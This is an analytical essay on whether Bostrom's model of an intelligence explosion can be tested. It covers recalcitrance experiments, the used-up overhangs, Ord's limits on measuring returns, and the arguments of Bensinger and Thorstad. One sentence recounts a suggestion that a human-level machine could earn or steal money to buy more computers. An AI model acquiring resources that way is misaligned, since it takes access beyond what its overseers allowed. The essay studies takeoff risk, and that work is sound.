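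Experiments like this are expensive. Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents in place of the extra researchers, which would cost less and would also test the kind of labour that matters for a takeoff. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The developers in METR's trial badly misjudged their own speed, so the managers' answers would need checking against at least a few real teams.

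Cunningham and colleagues would also like to see a randomized trial of extra capability. Anthropic could give half its researchers Opus 4.8 and the other half Opus 4.7, and compare their progress. If the values for the other two factors are right, a difference well above 15 percent would suggest that the loop can sustain itself, and one near zero that it can't.

All these designs would improve estimates of optimization power. They compare teams with different resources working on the same program, so they measure how labour, computing power and AI combine into effort, but not how hard the program will be to improve once it is better. To estimate recalcitrance, an experimenter has to keep the team the same and change the program, which the NanoGPT records would allow. The same agent could start from records 20, 50 and 78 with the same budget each time, and the resources it used to achieve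 a 1 percent gain at each stage would give a recalcitrance curve. The agent's training data would have to exclude the later records, because otherwise the agent could copy them.

*From Grind to Grasp* (October 2026) defines "recursive gain", a quantity that combines optimization power and recalcitrance. It is positive when a system helps to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Suppose a model needs 100 hours to make a training program 10 percent faster, and the successor it helped to build needs 80 hours for the next 10 percent. The gain is positive, but this could be either because the successor is a better designer or because the second improvement was easier.

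Having the old model make the second improvement as well would separate the explanations. If it needs 125 hours, the work has become 25 percent harder for the same designer, and the successor does it about 1.6 times as fast. The 25 percent is the change in recalcitrance and the factor of 1.6 is the change in the quality of effort, both in ordinary units. AI companies keep their old models, so they could make this comparison for any improvement small enough to repeat, though not for the months-long training of a new frontier model.

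## Whether the model can be falsified or defended as a heuristic

Giving an old AI model and its successor the same task could show that recalcitrance had risen. That result might refute one of Bostrom's claims without refuting the others. His chapter contains an equation, claims about how effort and recalcitrance will behave near the human level, and a forecast that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

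### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The rate of improvement equals effort divided by recalcitrance | Twice the effort on an identical copy of a program does not double the rate of improvement |
| Recalcitrance is low near the human level | Machines near that level need much more work for each further gain |
| Effort rises as machines approach and pass the human level | Investment stalls, or the machines contribute little to research |
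| A fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one | Decades pass between the human level and strong superintelligence |

No evidence can refute the equation if researchers calculate recalcitrance as a residual. Evidence can refute it if they measure effort separately and compare identical copies. The equation is almost certainly wrong in implying that improvement responds to effort immediately, since a new training method may take months to reach a finished model. This delay matters because, as Ord showed, rounds of improvement with a minimum length cannot produce a singularity.

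In an independent calculation of the dated case in Box 4, the machine improves once every three months, and its effort in each round depends on its intelligence at the start of that round. As before, outsiders alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. Eighteen months after the crossover, when Bostrom's version reaches infinity, the machine is only about seven times as intelligent as it was at the crossover. Its intelligence passes a thousandfold increase after 30 months and never becomes infinite. Observing this would refute the growth curve in Box 4, but a thousandfold increase in two and a half years would still fit Bostrom's forecast of a fast or moderate takeoff.

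Bostrom's prediction that promising machines would attract more people and money has held so far, as leading laboratories have grown quickly. But this was an easy test to pass. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without any of them coming to rival the rest of the world. Rising effort would support Bostrom's account of the crossover only if the rise were unusually large, and he doesn't say how large it would have to be.

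The forecast is hard to test in time for the answer to be useful. It also applies only if a takeoff occurs, so machines that stayed at the human level forever would not count against it. A slow takeoff would count against it without refuting it, because Bostrom could not rule one out. Suppose he had given a slow takeoff a 25 percent chance and a critic had given it 75 percent. If the takeoff then proved slow, someone who had trusted them equally should trust the critic three times as much. Bostrom gave no probability, so it is hard to say how much a slow takeoff should count against him.

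### What happened to the overhangs

Bostrom's claims about overhangs are easier to check. On page 71 he argues that recalcitrance would be low if a machine reached the human level before reading what people have written, since it could then read that text very quickly. Suppose a typical person scores 100 on some test, and reading everything would add 30 points to a machine's score. A machine that reached 100 without reading would soon rise to 130. If it had needed those 30 points to reach 100, the text would add nothing more.

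Developers trained language models on vast amounts of text from the start, and the models learned to read by processing it, so the condition in Bostrom's argument did not hold. Perhaps a human-level machine that had read nothing would improve quickly, but this is no longer a reason to expect low recalcitrance for the machines people are building.

Some members of the online reading group anticipated this when their discussion of the chapter opened on 20 October 2014. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* wrote that the content and hardware overhangs "both seem likely to have been used up already", and that they are one-off events anyway. This was probably Katja Grace, since the forum's *Reading Group* page lists her as the author of other posts in the series and, according to the introductory post, some of its author's thoughts are in the comments. Another commenter asked why a machine that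 could read so fast would not have read most of the internet while it was learning to read.

One participant suggested that the argument might still hold if machines could not read at all until someone found the right algorithm, since they would then have everything left to read. The same participant noted that a defender of Bostrom would have to explain this sudden change without appealing to the overhang. Language models in fact improved at reading over several generations, and read more text each time.

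A better reply is that reading still matters, but its gains came earlier than Bostrom expected. A machine that has read everything and then reaches human-level reasoning will already know much more than people do. It may therefore have less far to go to superintelligence, even though it can no longer get there by reading the same books.

Ord notes that the available training data lacks much information about context and about things that are hard to put into words. A machine would have to collect this information through experiments or practical work, so it is not an overhang that the machine could exploit in a few weeks.

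The hardware overhang has also largely disappeared. Bostrom's example of a system whose hardware could be expanded cheaply was a program that ran on a PC. The leading AI models depend on enormous data centres, a case Bostrom had allowed for, and nobody can quickly buy thousands of times as much hardware for them. One participant in the reading group suggested that a human-level machine could earn or steal the money for more computers, but thought this would matter only for a very small project, not one with a government's budget.

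A different hardware overhang does exist, because training a model takes much more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten to run. After training, the same chips could run 10,000 copies. The extra copies could rapidly increase research labour, but they wouldn't make any single copy more intelligent, and the company also needs chips for experiments.

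Bostrom's remaining possibility is that one last algorithmic insight might complete a system whose other parts were ready. A reading-group commenter thought this conceivable but rare on a large scale, and no more likely for AI than for other projects. Reasoning models are the nearest recent example. They have advanced much faster on Epoch AI's index than non-reasoning models, but they have not brought a leap to superintelligence. A later insight could still produce one, so the claim has not been refuted, but little evidence supports it.

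Without the text and hardware overhangs, the case for a fast takeoff depends much more on feedback, as predicted in the comment attributed here to Grace. Davidson and colleagues now base the case on this feedback, in which AI systems improve the software and hardware used to build their successors.

### What measurements over a limited range can show

Ord shows that testing for such feedback by measuring whether progress gets faster or slower as AI improves cannot settle whether there will be a singularity. Returns measured over a finite range can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out without strong assumptions about the shape of the whole curve.

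Suppose ability, A, starts at 1 and improves at a rate of either A^1.2 or A^0.8 per year until it reaches 100. After that, the rate may keep the same formula or switch to a different one that starts from the same value. The table gives independent calculations of what happens next.

| Rate up to A = 100 | Rate afterwards | Time from 100 to 100,000 | Time from 100 to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A^1.2 | still A^1.2 | 1.5 years | 2 years |
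| A^1.2 | proportional to A | 2.8 years | never |
| A^0.8 | still A^0.8 | 37 years | never |
| A^0.8 | proportional to A^1.2 | 9.4 years | 12.6 years |

Researchers could not tell the top two rows apart, or the bottom two, even if they had measured everything up to 100 perfectly, even though only one of the top two leads to a singularity.

The result damages Bostrom's forecast less than it damages claims about singularities, because his takeoff ends at superintelligence, not at infinity. If superintelligence corresponds to 100,000, both top rows describe a takeoff of a few years. In the bottom rows, though, the same past record is followed by a takeoff of either 37 years or less than ten. A forecaster needs to know the curve only up to superintelligence, but laboratories can't yet measure most of that stretch.

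The proposed laboratory experiments can therefore test feedback only near the current level of AI. A randomized trial of a slightly better model might show that feedback can sustain itself at that level, but not whether it would last through another thousandfold improvement. If the trial didn't show self-sustaining feedback, such feedback could still arise later, since AI might become much more useful to researchers.

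Repeating the experiments would help. Ord recommends looking at how returns have been changing, and at how quickly and how far the length of each round can fall. If the exponent in the table falls from 1.3 to 1.2 and then 1.1 over three successive tenfold improvements, progress is still accelerating, but perhaps not for much longer. An exponent that rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 1.0 may be more worrying, even though every value is lower.

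Someone who commits to a curve in advance can be proved wrong much sooner. A 1960 model predicted that hyperbolic growth would make the world's population infinite by 2026. On a simple hyperbola with that end date, a population of 4 billion in 1975 should have doubled to 8 billion by about 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6 billion, so the curve had failed about 25 years before its predicted singularity.

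Ord argues that a hyperbola is a successful model if it fits a substantial part of the growth better than equally simple alternatives, even if it fails later. To refute Box 4 by this standard, a critic would have to show that the curve fails before superintelligence, not just that intelligence cannot become infinite.

### The defence of rough ideas

The defence of the model as a heuristic is that Bostrom never offered a curve to test. He called the equation "merely qualitative" and the scenarios in Box 4 "for illustration only".

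Bensinger, in his reply to Davis for MIRI, argues that a rough idea can be better than a precise measurement that overstates how much people know. He imagines a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing. The merchant notices that writing preserves good ideas and passes them to people he will never meet, and that good ideas often lead to better ones. He concludes that if writing becomes popular enough, "society's knowledge level" will rise faster and faster, and might greatly improve human life.

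The merchant has no unit for society's knowledge level, and Bensinger accepts that the concept is too coarse for precise predictions. Several historical breakthroughs could each count as a knowledge explosion in a different sense. Even so, the merchant's prediction was better than the common views that knowledge only declines or that nothing ever changes. Bensinger concludes that a vague quantity can be useful for prediction and can rest on good evidence.

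This is a good reason to think an idea can be useful without units. Bostrom's model is useful in the same way because it separates effort from difficulty. If a laboratory doubles its staff and then improves its systems twice as fast, the model suggests that the added effort explains the gain, which is simpler than supposing that AI became easier to improve. The model also shows that rising difficulty alone doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, since effort might rise faster. Even Benthall, who tried to refute Bostrom, found the model useful for spelling out intuitions.

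But the merchant was right only about the direction of change. The growth he foresaw took thousands of years, and nothing in his reasoning ruled out a few decades. He could have used the same reasoning to predict that knowledge would probably explode within his grandchildren's lifetimes, and he would have been badly wrong. Bostrom's forecast is about speed, so the merchant's example doesn't support it.

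Hindsight also makes the example look more persuasive. Another merchant might have noticed that irrigation canals produced larger harvests, which fed more workers to dig more canals. He could have predicted explosive growth in farming on the same grounds, but the supply of water and suitable land would have stopped it. Both merchants correctly identified feedback, but they needed evidence about its limits to know which kind would continue.

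### Why a heuristic cannot make an explosion likely

The strongest objection to the heuristic defence is that it justifies the equation but not the forecast. The claim that feedback speeds up progress can be a rough idea, but the claim that a takeoff will likely be explosive is about probability, so it requires some reason to think that slower takeoffs are less likely.

The earlier family of curves, R = kI^p, gives no basis for choosing a range of values for p, yet the probability of a takeoff within a given time depends on that range. Suppose the machine supplies all the effort, k is 26 months, and superintelligence is a thousand times the human level. The takeoff then lasts less than 20 years if p is below about 0.08. Someone who considers every value of p from −1 to 1 equally likely should give this a probability of 54 percent. The probability is 72 percent if the range is −1 to ½, and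 39 percent if it is −½ to 1.

A defender could point out that Bostrom doesn't rely on the equation alone, but also gives reasons to expect low recalcitrance and rising effort. Those reasons are claims about machines and the people who build them, so they need evidence even if the equation is only a heuristic. The failure of two of the overhangs counts against the forecast even if Bostrom meant the mathematics loosely.

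### How much evidence the forecast needs

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad criticises the claim that self-improving machines will go through a long period of accelerating growth and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He calls this claim extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the particular evidence for it. It therefore requires extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive scenarios are not enough.

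Two people can agree about the strength of Bostrom's arguments and still disagree about his conclusion, because under Bayes' rule the answer also depends on the probability they started with. Suppose the evidence is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who began at 1 percent should move to about 9 percent, while someone who began at 20 percent should move to about 71 percent.

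Thorstad credits Bostrom with offering specific reasons that a critic can examine, which supports using the model to organise an argument. However, he finds each reason inadequate. Better hardware, more reading and improvements to whole brain emulations are all plausible, but Bostrom does not show that any of them would make a machine superintelligent. Humanity already has the knowledge in the Library of Congress, for instance, and "this knowledge has only taken us so far". Thorstad thinks the suggestions of a single key insight and a sudden shift to general reasoning merely restate the hope of an explosion.

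His positive case for slower growth begins with the observation that research tends to get harder. Regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to double the capacity of computer chips rose 18-fold. Even if each round of improvement made research only 10 percent less productive, productivity would fall by a factor of nearly 200 after 50 rounds.

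Thorstad acknowledges that people who expect an explosion usually accept that research gets harder. They reply that effort could grow faster than difficulty, and his own figure for chips supports them. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity doubled about 21.5 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort doubled 4.2 times. That is about five doublings of capacity for each doubling of effort, close to the figure Davidson and colleagues report for hardware. If machines supplied research effort in proportion to chip capacity, and nothing else slowed them down, progress would accelerate.

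Thorstad says the record for chips shows rising recalcitrance, which is true if recalcitrance means the effort needed for each doubling of capacity. But Bostrom defines it as the effort needed for each additional unit, and by that definition it fell about 165,000-fold, because capacity rose nearly three-million-fold while effort rose 18-fold. Thorstad is right that effort rose, whereas Bostrom's calculation assumed it was constant. Correcting that assumption makes recalcitrance fall roughly as I^(−0.8) instead of I^(−1), which still gives hyperbolic growth in the simple model.

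Thorstad's objection therefore depends on whether intelligence keeps pace with hardware, and he argues that it does not. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modelling oil reservoirs. He adds that if intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

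Ord's point that linear progress in Elo is exponential progress in strength weakens the evidence from games, though he is not replying to Thorstad. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate. He also asks them to explain why a higher score would bring a proportional gain in the ability to design AI, but the time horizon doesn't provide that explanation.

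Defenders can avoid the problem by counting research labour instead of intelligence. But that predicts only a huge workforce of machines of current intelligence, so defenders also need a separate argument that those machines could produce something far more intelligent.

Thorstad also cites bottlenecks as a reason for doubt. If nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. But Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept the same shape, because it would produce a decade of progress every year. If people without AI's help would need 30 years to get from human-level machines to superintelligence, a tenfold speed-up would reduce this to three, which is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition even though the bottleneck still applies.

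It would not, however, be the sustained acceleration that Thorstad set out to criticise. In this respect, the forecast in *Superintelligence* is weaker than the claim he attacks. It is also weaker than he reports. He says Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff "highly likely", but Bostrom writes on page 77 only that it "looks more likely" than a slow one. The weaker forecast needs less evidence, but it still needs some, and Bostrom acknowledges, while introducing the case for a slow takeoff, that a transition of this speed and size "lacks precedent outside myth and religion".

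Bensinger, writing before Thorstad, suggests another view of the burden of proof. He says that unexpected obstacles might slow AI down, but that people should not gamble on them. This is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff, but it is not evidence that one will happen. Preparing can make sense even if the probability is low, just as a homeowner can sensibly insure against a fire that will probably never happen.
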